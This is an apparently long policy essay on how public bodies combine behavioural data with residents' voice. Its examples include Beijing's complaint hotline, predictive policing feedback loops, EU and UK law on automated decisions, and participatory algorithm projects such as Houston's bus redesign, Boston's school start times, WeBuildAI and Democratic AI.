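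5. The answers feed into response, resolution and satisfaction rates. Each month the city ranks its 343 streets and towns, and its party secretary names the top and bottom ten. The rates also count in officials' performance evaluations.

This gives officials a strong reason to cooperate. Li and colleagues watched a street official put a stalled case on the screen at a district meeting and tell a bureau chief that the bureau's late report was lowering the street's score. An official told the researchers that such a confrontation would have been unthinkable before the reform. Some officials also began looking for problems before anyone called. One district inspected air conditioners in June to reduce complaints in July.

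### The city's figures

The city's own figures show excellent results. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) reports 24.2 million requests in 2024, up 12.9% from 2023, with 96.7% resolved and a satisfaction rate of 97%. People.cn's *Beijing Review* puts the resolution and satisfaction rates for 2025 at 97.3% and 97.7%. Municipal data in Li and colleagues' study show that the average time to resolve a request fell from over 20 days to under five. The share of multi-agency cases that officials resolved jointly rose from 42% in 2017 to 78% in 2022.

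The total number of complaints to Beijing's hotline is a poor measure of conditions on the city's streets, because many tourism and ticketing companies are registered there and draw complaints from all over China. The resolution and satisfaction rates come from the government that runs the hotline, and its officials benefit when the rates rise. The rates may accurately record what callers said, but they don't show how many problems, such as blocked drains, stayed fixed.

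The city reports fewer complaints in 2024 about heating, water, schools and parks. Services may have improved, or residents may have given up calling.

### What researchers found

Both research teams saw the system from inside, but neither was fully independent of the city. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues drew on 42 interviewees from a project commissioned by the city's government affairs agency. Li and colleagues conducted 42 interviews and had insider access that let them attend internal meetings.

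Both studies found severe pressure on local staff. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues describe the head of a low-ranked street who had to explain the ranking in six interviews with district superiors within a week. Officials complained that only a few decimal points separated the scores of streets and towns. One town handled about 600 cases a month. If the hotline surveyed every caller, one dissatisfied caller would lower the town's satisfaction rate by about 0.17 percentage points, which could be enough to drop it several places in the ranking.

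Officials must also investigate and write reports on requests they can't grant, such as challenges to school admissions or to the demolition of illegal buildings. A separate daily report lists the ten streets and towns with the most requests. An official from a town on the list said the town's party secretary had to meet disciplinary inspectors as a result. This ranking penalises places where people call readily as well as places where more things are broken, and it gives officials a reason to discourage calls.

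There is less evidence of gaming. A street official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that residents were learning to word complaints so that the system automatically marked them as urgent. Li and colleagues argue that the deadlines tempt officials into quick fixes that close a case without dealing with the cause, but they infer this from theory and research on other programmes, and didn't measure how often it happens in Beijing. The hotline's records could be used to test this, since a badly unblocked drain should lead to another complaint from the same address.

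Zhang Xiaojin, who directs an institute for digital government at Tsinghua University, said in an interview with Zheng (2026) that officials are starting to put effectiveness ahead of efficiency when they evaluate China's hotlines. This would help only if the new measures are harder to satisfy with a quick fix.

### Answering upwards

Residents' ratings affect local officials' careers, but that doesn't make the officials accountable to residents. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues conclude that officials answer to their superiors, who decide which requests matter and how to score them. During the pandemic, speed counted for 40% of the score on COVID-related requests, compared with 20% on ordinary ones. The caller's satisfaction counted for only 20% on COVID-related requests, and callers had no say in the weighting.

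Li and colleagues see the hotline mainly as a cheap way for leaders to monitor their staff. Inspectors can't visit every street, but residents will report a blocked drain for free. This works well when the staff are the problem, but badly when residents object to a policy, because the complaint goes to someone who can't change it. In autumn 2022, the hotline received a large number of complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care that street-level officials had no power to resolve.

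Beijing's leaders use the complaints to set priorities. In 2024 they picked 13 common types of problem, such as traffic around schools, and the city says it completed 372 tasks and introduced 104 policies in response. Complaints can therefore influence policy, but only if leaders choose to act on them. An elected mayor can also ignore complaints, but the people who made them can vote against the mayor at the next election.

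### Patrols and crime records

Records can mislead even when nobody tries to game them. Imagine two districts with the same amount of crime, where each patrol discovers ten offences a month wherever it goes. By chance, district A starts with 60 recorded offences and district B with 40. The police have ten patrols and decide each month where to send them:

| Rule for sending patrols | A's records after 5 months | B's records after 5 months | A's share |
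|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded offences | 360 | 240 | 60% |
| All to the district with more recorded offences | 560 | 40 | 93% |

Under the first rule, new data never correct the initial accident. Under the second, A soon looks 14 times as dangerous as B. A forecaster who tested either rule against new records would conclude that it worked, because the patrols keep finding crime where earlier records led them to expect it.

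The first rule can also go badly wrong if the districts differ slightly. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that if patrols find even a little more crime in A, proportional patrols will eventually go almost entirely to A. They proposed correcting this by giving less weight to discoveries in districts that patrols already visit often.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published crime-prediction algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was about equally common among Black and white residents, but the algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show what happened in any city that used the software.

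Drug offences are close to the worst case for feedback between patrols and crime records, because police rarely find out about them without searching. For burglary or car theft, patrols may prevent more crime than they discover, so recorded crime could fall where patrols go. Police can also reduce the feedback by training a model only on crimes that victims report, since victims can call from anywhere.

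But some victims are more likely to call than others, as with broken street lamps, so a model trained on their reports can send patrols to the safer district. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova studied this in 2021 with a simulation based on surveys of crime victims in Bogotá, Colombia. Predicted hot spots shifted from high-crime districts where few victims reported crimes to districts with higher reporting rates, which would have left some places with too few patrols and others with too many.

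The Bogotá study depended on surveys that asked residents about crimes, including those they hadn't reported. A public body that allocates inspectors or repair crews could get similar evidence by sending a small share of them to addresses picked at random. They would find nothing wrong at many of those addresses, but the results wouldn't depend on who had complained or where crews had gone before.

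## Consent, reasons and the right to object

Suppose a city could predict from travel records which bus network its residents would like best, more accurately than any survey or vote. It might still owe them a say, because knowing what people want doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for them. The philosopher David Estlund replied to experts who think they should rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher raises a similar problem about software in *The Threat of Algocracy*. Setting aside privacy concerns, he asks whether public decisions are still legitimate when they depend on algorithms that the people affected can't follow or take part in.

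### What voice adds to a good prediction

People can give reasons for what they do. Suppose hardly anyone boards at the stop outside a hospital, so a model trained on boardings recommends closing it. A woman who uses a wheelchair could tell the city that the kerb there is too high for the bus ramp, so she gets off at the next stop and doubles back. The city should fix the kerb, even if the model predicted next month's boardings perfectly. Her reason also applies to other stops with high kerbs, and it may persuade residents who have never needed a ramp.

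People who speak up also know that they are taking part. Somebody who boards a bus hasn't agreed to let the city treat the trip as a vote for the route. John Locke argued in the 17th century that merely travelling on a country's highways counts as tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. A rider with no car is in a similar position. Even if the city announced that it plans routes from boardings, she would still have to get to work, so her boarding the bus wouldn't show that she consented.

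Finally, people can contest a result, even if the city starts from behaviour rather than voice. The city could draft a network from boardings, publish it with an explanation, and change it when somebody shows that the model is wrong about a street. But objecting takes effort, so the people who object may be those who already file complaints.

### The case for leaving people alone

Collecting behavioural data takes none of residents' time. If 50,000 riders each spent two hours at a meeting about the timetable, they would spend 100,000 hours in total, or about 57 years of full-time work. The data also include night-shift workers and parents of small children who never attend meetings, whereas some groups turn out and complain more than others.

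Behavioural data also gives skilled speakers less of an advantage. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders cited research on American juries in which men talked more than women and jurors tended to choose higher-status people to lead them. When a barrister and a cleaner catch the same bus, each adds one to the passenger count, however well the barrister argues. Defenders of behavioural data can fairly say that counting the cleaner's trip takes her more seriously than inviting her to a meeting during her shift.

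These are good reasons not to let public meetings set the timetable, but much weaker reasons to deny residents any chance to object, because a right to object takes no time from people who are happy with the result.

### Choice against voice in British public services

British policymakers had a version of this argument about schools and hospitals in the 2000s. The economist Julian Le Grand, who had advised Tony Blair's government, wanted users to choose between competing providers while the state continued to pay, an arrangement known as a *quasi-market*. His *Introduction to The Other Invisible Hand* (2007) compares it with three alternatives: trusting professionals, setting targets, and relying on voice. He thought all four had merits but that choice and competition had the most potential in most situations.

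Le Grand argues in *A better class of choice* that complaints procedures and patient forums are cumbersome and have little power unless dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. Choice, he writes, "gives power to voice." He adds that voice favours better-off people, who are more likely to have friends or relatives working in the health service.

The Nigerian railway Hirschman described got worse when customers left, but it could fall back on public money. In a quasi-market, a school that loses pupils loses their funding, so its managers have a reason to find out why they left, though the remaining pupils may still have a few years of poor schooling.

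In *The Other Le Grand*, Greener and Powell test Le Grand's 2007 claims against conditions he had set out in earlier work. To succeed, a quasi-market needs enough competing providers, which a town with one hospital lacks. Users need good information, and the costs of contracts and administration must be smaller than the gains. Providers must also care about losing money and must not *cream-skim*, which means picking the users who are cheapest or easiest to serve, as a school does when it quietly turns away difficult pupils.

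The evidence from hospitals is disputed. In 2011 Zack Cooper and colleagues found that after English patients gained more choice of hospital, death rates from heart attacks fell faster in areas with more competition. Allyson Pollock and other critics objected that people having a heart attack don't choose their hospital. Cooper's team had used heart attack deaths as a measure of a hospital's general quality. That is reasonable, but it means the link between patients' choices and the lower death rates is indirect.

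*Quasi-Market versus State Provision of Public Services* (Le Grand, 2011) argues that quasi-markets can promote users' freedom and autonomy if certain practical conditions hold. This case for choice doesn't transfer easily to AI that learns from usage records. A patient who picks a hospital knowingly makes a choice. A model that studies bus trips gives riders no new options, and their trips put pressure on the bus company only if its funding depends on ridership. For some services, such as street lighting, users have no other provider to choose.

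### Regulation by algorithm

In 2013 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments should regulate more like a spam filter. In "Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation", a chapter in *Beyond Transparency*, he argued that they should understand the outcome they want, measure in real time whether they are achieving it, use algorithms to adjust as data arrive, and periodically check whether the algorithms are working. He thought officials paid too much attention to rules and not enough to results.

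His best example is a government job-search website for American veterans that cost $5 million a year. When he asked how many people used it, the answer was "a couple of hundred". A senior official told him it would be a good idea to calculate the cost per user of government websites, which implied that nobody did so routinely. Usage data can expose waste that might never come up at a public meeting.

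In *The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2013), the critic Evgeny Morozov objected that a constant supply of data lets administrators bypass bargaining, coalition-building and deliberation, and solve public problems without justifying themselves to citizens. They can instead nudge each person by appealing to self-interest. He cited the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's point that when a model uses thousands of variables, a government may be able to tell someone only that the algorithm singled them out based on previous cases.

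Morozov defended privacy within limits. He drew on Spiros Simitis, a German data protection commissioner, who warned in 1985 that automated systems would adjust people to standard behaviour instead of improving their ability to decide. But Simitis also thought that citizens who kept everything private would deprive each other of the information they need for public debate.

Morozov's criticism is too sweeping as a reply to O'Reilly. Politics would continue under O'Reilly's scheme, though mostly in the legislature, because he wanted elected lawmakers to set the goals, rights and limits. He also conceded that officials might put data to new uses, and that tracking drivers' speed means tracking their location. He wanted strict safeguards and data that outsiders could audit.

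An objection that McCormick put to O'Reilly on Twitter in 2014 seems stronger. He asked whether some problems rule out a deep understanding of the desired outcome because people's values conflict. O'Reilly imagined speed limits that adjust automatically to traffic and weather to make roads safe. But the safest speed is zero, so any higher limit trades some safety for shorter journeys, and no sensor can measure how many injuries an hour saved is worth. O'Reilly also thought passengers' ratings could replace much taxi regulation, "seemingly with no ill effect". In Taiwan's dispute over Uber, people argued about insurance and licensing, which passengers' ratings of drivers don't cover.

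### Whether other people can speak for claimants

If asking users directly is expensive, a public body might instead ask a general sample of people, or rely on well-meaning officials to imagine what users want. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well these substitutes work for AI that decides welfare claims.

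In the first of three experiments, 987 Americans rated 36 imaginary AI systems. Each was one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. People rated their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some gave their own view, while others had to take the opposite perspective, with non-claimants answering as claimants would and claimants answering as non-claimants would.

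In the second experiment, 1,462 people in Britain answered questions about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. About half were claimants. People answering for the other group earned 3p for each answer within five points of that group's average.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false rejections that people would accept to save a week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
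| Claimants' support for AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Claimants' guess about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low |
| Non-claimants' guess about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |

Claimants were warier of AI than non-claimants in both countries. Only a fifth of the Americans were claimants, so the average of all the American answers would be about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 from the claimants'. A government that used the overall average would rely mainly on the views of people who would never deal with the system.

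The claim that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them has weaker support. In Britain, the claimants' error of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance, while the non-claimants' error clearly wasn't. Non-claimants did no better if they knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim soon. But in the American experiment, both groups were wrong by similar amounts. All the gaps are also small on a 100-point scale.

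In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, with no option to choose a public servant. Claimants gave accuracy 9% less weight than non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much. Fear of mistakes therefore doesn't seem to explain why claimants were warier. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Researchers can't identify those things from a survey limited to speed and accuracy, but claimants could explain them in answer to an open question.

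Telling some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no statistically significant effect on their support for AI, even though they believed it. This is awkward for the argument that people should be able to contest decisions, but an appeal may still be worth having because it can correct a wrongful rejection. A government shouldn't, however, expect the promise of an appeal to make people accept a less accurate system. The choices were all hypothetical, and a claimant who had just lost her rent money might value an appeal more.

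### AI that decides and AI that helps

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and asked more directly who should decide. When asked how they would most like their community to handle decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to, so most of the resistance to having decisions made for them isn't specific to AI.

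Doubts about AI's competence can't fully explain the answers either. More than a third of respondents (36.6%) agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, yet very few wanted it to. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many respondents seem to share Estlund's view that being right doesn't by itself give someone the authority to rule.

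People were more relaxed about using AI for routine matters and for help. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than have a longer meeting in person. For decisions about local services, 46.7% wanted help from AI and 35.8% from a person. But only 9.5% would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place.

Respondents may overstate how much they want to decide for themselves. In the survey, 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. Given the low turnout in votes on public budgets, many of them probably wouldn't take part. Nearly half also said a main obstacle was that their view wouldn't change anything, which a report can't fix.

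The Collective Intelligence Project recruited the sample online, and 67% of participants were under 35. It doesn't present the sample as representative. It also reports no question about a system that learns from what people do without asking them, which is the alternative that matters most here.

### What the law requires

Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to object when a public body uses their personal data for a public task. The body must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law that includes safeguards authorises them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if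 a lender relies heavily on the score. A public body therefore can't assume that Article 22 stops applying to an automated score because an employee signs off on the result.

Britain has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions, as long as people receive information about them and can give their views, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

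The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI that authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). They are included because claimants typically depend on this help and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities (*Recital 58*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

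The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that ranks people for a limited number of home-care hours, which it classes as high-risk. It also classes software that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though an employee then investigates. Software that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable services and pre-fill their applications is not high-risk, because it doesn't judge eligibility.

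Public bodies should assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and tell people when it contributes to decisions about them, according to recitals reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that an operator can avoid this right by arguing that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and so isn't high-risk.

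As of December 2026, the main high-risk duties aren't in force. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026 but changed the dates in July. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new ones:

- *2 December 2027:* the duties begin for benefit systems and other uses on the same list.
- *2 August 2030:* public authorities must bring older systems into line. Until then, a system already in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly.

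The right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it isn't among the postponed articles. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so claimants may struggle to rely on the right before then.

None of these rights helps much when a city uses boarding counts to cut a bus route. Counts that identify nobody aren't personal data, the cut isn't a decision about one individual, and a bus route probably isn't an essential assistance benefit. British consultation law fits such cases better. The *Gunning principles*, named after a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, London, require a public body that consults to:

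- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
- give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently
- allow enough time for a response
- consider the responses conscientiously before deciding.

Watching people board buses meets none of these conditions. A council would struggle to meet the first if it consulted only after using a model to settle the new network, and the second if it couldn't explain the model. If AI summarises the responses, councillors would probably still need to show that they had considered what people said.

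However, there is no general duty to consult. Such a duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice, though a council that consults voluntarily must also do it properly. Remedies can also come late. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court endorsed the principles and ruled that Haringey, a London council, had consulted unlawfully on cutting help with council tax because it hadn't properly mentioned alternatives, such as raising the tax or using its reserves. By then the cuts had been in force for about a year and a half, and the court didn't order the council to consult again.

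## Systems that combine behaviour and voice

A public body can let residents, or people acting for them, decide what a service should achieve and how much each aim matters, then use behavioural data to help predict which plan will achieve those aims. Combining the two signals doesn't always help. In Indonesia, a hybrid of village rankings and a formula was no more accurate than village rankings alone and led to more complaints.

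In its simplest form, the division of work looks like this:

`score of a plan = sum over aims of (weight of the aim × predicted result)`

Suppose a city is choosing between two bus networks that cost the same:

| | Fewer, busier routes | More, quieter routes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted boardings a day | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Residents near a stop | 70% | 90% |
| Score if a percentage point of coverage is worth 50 boardings | 13,500 | 12,500 |
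| Score if it is worth 150 boardings | 20,500 | 21,500 |

Past travel can help predict boardings, and a map gives the share of residents near a stop. Neither shows how many boardings a percentage point of coverage is worth, so somebody has to decide. Yang and Scheurer report that committee members in Winterthur made this kind of decision themselves. Before the algorithm ran, they voted on how to divide the budget between individual votes and shared aims.

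### Houston's bus network

Houston's transit agency, METRO, replaced its whole bus network overnight in August 2015. Planners drew the routes without AI, but they divided the work in this way. Jarrett Walker, a consultant on the project, describes the process in *Houston's reimagined network* (Human Transit, 2015).

Walker asked METRO's board and a group of stakeholders how much of the operating budget should go towards attracting as many riders as possible. The rest would pay for *coverage*, meaning service in places where few people ride but some badly need a bus. He estimated that only 55–60% of METRO's existing service was in places an agency would choose purely to attract riders. After reviewing several scenarios, the board asked for a plan that raised this to 80%. Without new money, that meant cutting coverage service by about half. Planners could then place routes using predictors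 of ridership, such as population density and whether people can walk to a stop.

The stakeholders had seen on a map which residents would lose service. Those residents were furious when the plan became public, especially in the north-east, where the population was shrinking and many roads had no pavement. METRO responded by adding about $12 million, or 4%, to the budget for local routes, according to The Texas Tribune's *As Houston's overhaul draws new riders, other cities mulling bus changes* (2016). Residents' objections therefore changed the plan even after the board had chosen its weights.

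Ridership was down 4% after two months, but by November it was 4% higher than a year earlier (Streetsblog, *Ridership on the upswing after Houston's bus network redesign*, 2016). Average monthly ridership over the first ten months was 3.3% higher than in the ten months before. Streets.mn (2019) notes that these periods cover different seasons, but ridership rose only 0.5% in Austin and fell 4% in Dallas over the same period, so the season probably doesn't explain all of Houston's rise. The extra money is a bigger complication, because ridership grew no faster than the budget for local routes.

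It is also hard to tell how many people lost out. *METRO Bus Network Redesign, Houston*, published by NACTO, an association of city transport officials, says that less than half a percent of existing riders ended up more than a quarter of a mile from a bus. That figure leaves out anyone who had already given up on the bus. Boarding counts can also miss losses, because people who keep riding are counted even if their service got worse. One rider told The Texas Tribune that her nearest stop was now half a mile from home, so she drives to a different route and catches the bus there.

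### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's school district used an optimiser to decide when each school should start. Start times affect the budget because one bus can serve several schools in turn. If three schools each need ten buses and all start at 8:15, the district needs 30 buses. If they start an hour apart, ten may be enough.

The district surveyed parents and staff and held public meetings. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then built an algorithm to find a timetable that cut costs, let teenagers start later, got young children home earlier and treated racial groups more equally. The new timetable changed the start times of 84% of schools, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15.

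Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the school committee, says that 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered the survey. One question asked them to rate start times from 7:00 to 9:30, for themselves or their own child, on a scale from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". The most popular range was 8:00 to 8:30.

These ratings showed which times people liked but not what they would give up to get them. If most parents want 8:15, the district learns that it can't please everyone, but not whether parents would rather pay for more buses or send some children at 7:15. Opponents of the plan made a similar point in the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*. They wrote that parents had supported later starts for high schools, but that the district hadn't asked whether they would accept earlier starts for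 elementary schools. The ratings also couldn't show how disruptive a change would be for a family whose jobs and childcare were arranged around the old times.

The district published the new times in December 2017, and more than 8,000 people signed a petition against them. Superintendent Tommy Chang defended the plan as fairer. In elementary schools, 10% of white students, 27% of Latino students and 31% of Black students started before 8:00, and the plan would have made these shares nearly equal by raising each to just under half (WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017)). The district's figures for students of all ages were more favourable to the plan. About 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, up from at most 39%.

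The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was among the plan's opponents. It and a civil rights lawyers' group argued that poorer families had less flexibility to adjust. The district dropped the new start times within about two weeks, giving up as much as $15 million in savings. It kept the algorithm's bus routes, which save an estimated $3–5 million a year.

Ellen Goodman, the law professor who wrote The Regulatory Review's account, thinks it might have helped to let families try the model before the district settled on a plan. She also accepts that too many families may have found the changes unacceptable however the district explained them. Even so, the district could have learned that from a survey about trade-offs before the vote.

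### San Francisco's second attempt

Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston project, later helped San Francisco change the start times of all 133 of its public schools. According to UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules*, his team used a simpler estimate of bus costs, so the software produced a timetable in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. It found thousands that were good enough, and officials could tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add constraints and see which timetables remained. People often discover what matters to them only when they see a result they dislike, and a fast tool lets them adjust the aims and try again.

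The district chose three start times (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30) and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. In a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). A Georgia Tech student poster (2023) reports an average satisfaction score of 3.26 across 6,304 survey responses, with averages of 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families.

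San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts for older students, and online teaching during the pandemic had already disrupted families' routines. This makes it hard to tell how much the tool contributed. The tool also gave control to officials rather than families. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a more recent project on the city's school zones, aims to extend that control to the public. Its abstract notes that people usually have to state their preferences before they see any feasible map, and proposes using language models to help them respond to draft maps instead.

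### WeBuildAI

The charity 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh collects surplus food from donors such as shops and sends volunteers to deliver it to organisations that feed people. A nearby food pantry is convenient for the volunteer, but a shelter further away may need the food more. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let the people involved build an algorithm to decide where each donation goes.

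The participants were three employees, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers, according to the course slides *Social Choice and AI*. The method had four main steps:

1. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in things like distance, poverty and how recently they had received food.
2. Software used the answers to build a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whichever version represented them better.
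3. When a donation arrived, each model ranked the possible recipients.
4. The system combined the rankings by Borda count and recommended the recipients with the highest scores.

Participants also decided how much the votes of each group should count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight. This can change the outcome. Suppose a donation could go to a shelter, a pantry or a school:

| Group | Ranking | Weight |
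|---|---|---|
| Staff | Shelter, pantry, school | 40% |
| Recipients | Shelter, school, pantry | 30% |
| Volunteers | Pantry, school, shelter | 20% |
| Donors | Pantry, school, shelter | 10% |

With two points for first place and one for second, the shelter wins 1.4 points to the pantry's 1.0. If all four groups had equal weight, the pantry would win 1.25 to 1.0.

According to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also report that the process improved procedural fairness and the distribution of donations. The models predicted votes that nobody had cast, so they could be wrong about a particular delivery. In 2019, Anson Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count is fairly robust to random errors of this kind. That robustness wouldn't help if the models made the same mistake for everyone,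 such as omitting something that all the participants cared about.

Participants also can't use such a system to question the options it gives them. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices* makes this criticism using the example of school assignment, where a parent who ranks five schools can't say that she would rather the district improved the nearest one. This limitation is common. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and found that participants in most of them gave input on specific settings but couldn't make the key design decisions.

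Researchers are still working on problems that WeBuildAI raised seven years ago. One is that the same people may lose every time. If 60% of the models always prefer nearby recipients, the other 40% could be outvoted on every delivery for years. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a rule for ranking options that is meant to make a sequence of decisions proportional. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) considers AI systems assembled from parts that different people contribute, and suggests that each contributor's model could rank the options, as in WeBuildAI. But its researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally, and say they have not implemented collective governance.

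### Democratic AI

Participants in WeBuildAI described their priorities in advance. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind instead let people try out rules and vote on them. Groups of four played a game in which players received coins, often in unequal amounts, and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined each player's share.

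Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while the other three have two coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three simple rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

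The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. A second AI system then tried out sharing rules on these simulated players and learned one that would win as many of their votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule and voted for the one they wanted to use again.

The learned rule won majorities against all three kinds of rule in the table. It most resembled the third, but gave very little to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Votes supplied the aim, and records of play showed how people would respond to each rule. The players knew what they were voting on because they had just played under both rules, whereas Boston's parents had rated start times without seeing a timetable.

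However, a rule that wins votes isn't necessarily fair. Three poorer players can outvote a richer one whatever the merits, and Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained to please majorities could mistreat minorities. A few rounds of a coin game also leave out most of what makes public budgets hard to agree on, such as old promises and people who can't vote.

In a 2024 follow-up, Koster and colleagues trained a system to maximise players' total gains from a shared resource that could run out. It learned to temporarily give less to people who kept too much for themselves. The researchers studied what it did and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players. This rule worked about as well and was more popular. If this holds outside the laboratory, a city could use AI to find a good rule and then adopt a version that residents can read. Some of these researchers also helped build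 the Habermas Machine.

### When choices and reasons disagree

The division of work becomes harder when a person's choices and explanation suggest different priorities. Ellis and Huang found that AI models from different developers resolve such conflicts differently. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking the person.

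One study used a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, to try to work out how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination. In the consultation, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave written reasons.

The simplest method uses only the points. A table lists which values are relevant to which policies, and each value's score is the sum of the points a resident gave to the policies it is relevant to. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting residents generate their own energy and 40 to a plan led by the municipality. If cost-effectiveness is relevant to both policies but self-determination only to the first, cost-effectiveness scores 100 and self-determination 60.

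But suppose she supports the first policy because people should decide for themselves, and she doesn't mention cost. One of the researchers' methods then subtracts those 60 points from cost-effectiveness, on the grounds that cost wasn't why she chose the policy. Cost-effectiveness is left with 40 points, and self-determination comes first. The correction matters because the table marked cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so the points alone ranked it first for everybody.

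Two evaluators read a sample of people's choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the best combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. This evidence is limited because the evaluators had also read the reasons, and they agreed with each other on only 45% of the comparisons they both made. Reasons alone also did almost as well as reasons and choices combined.

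A more basic objection to giving reasons priority is that people may write what sounds respectable. Somebody who wants solar panels to save money might write about the climate. The software can also misread what people write. Liscio and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI agent should check its interpretation with the person, starting with people whose choices and reasons conflict most. They can then correct any misreading or, if the conflict is real, reconsider their choice or add another reason.

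So far the evidence for choosing people this way is disappointing. The researchers simulated the process on the finished survey, using existing labels in place of people's answers. Starting with the largest conflicts improved the estimates no more than picking people at random. This method tended to select people who had written very little, because a person who gives one reason leaves most of the values tied. The simulation couldn't test the most interesting part of the proposal, which is what people would do when told that their choices and reasons disagreed. For now, a city that wants to check its interpretations could start with a random sample.

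### Working out what a policy values

A public body can also adopt a policy that doesn't fit its stated aims. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, who designed the robust formulas for phone data, address this in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022). They work backwards from who a programme puts first to the values that would justify that choice.

A programme might give a household priority because it would benefit a lot or because officials care more about households like it. The method separates these explanations by treating priority as:

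`priority = weight on the household × sum over outcomes of (value of the outcome × effect on the household)`

The researchers first use machine learning to estimate how much each household would gain in outcomes such as consumption, health and schooling. They then look for the weights and values that best explain the programme's actual ranking.

Suppose a programme would benefit a rural household by 30 units and an urban one by 15, and gives the rural household 20% higher priority. If officials valued benefits to both households equally, the rural household's priority would be twice the urban one's. The ranking therefore implies that they value a benefit to the rural household only 60% as much as the same benefit to the urban one.

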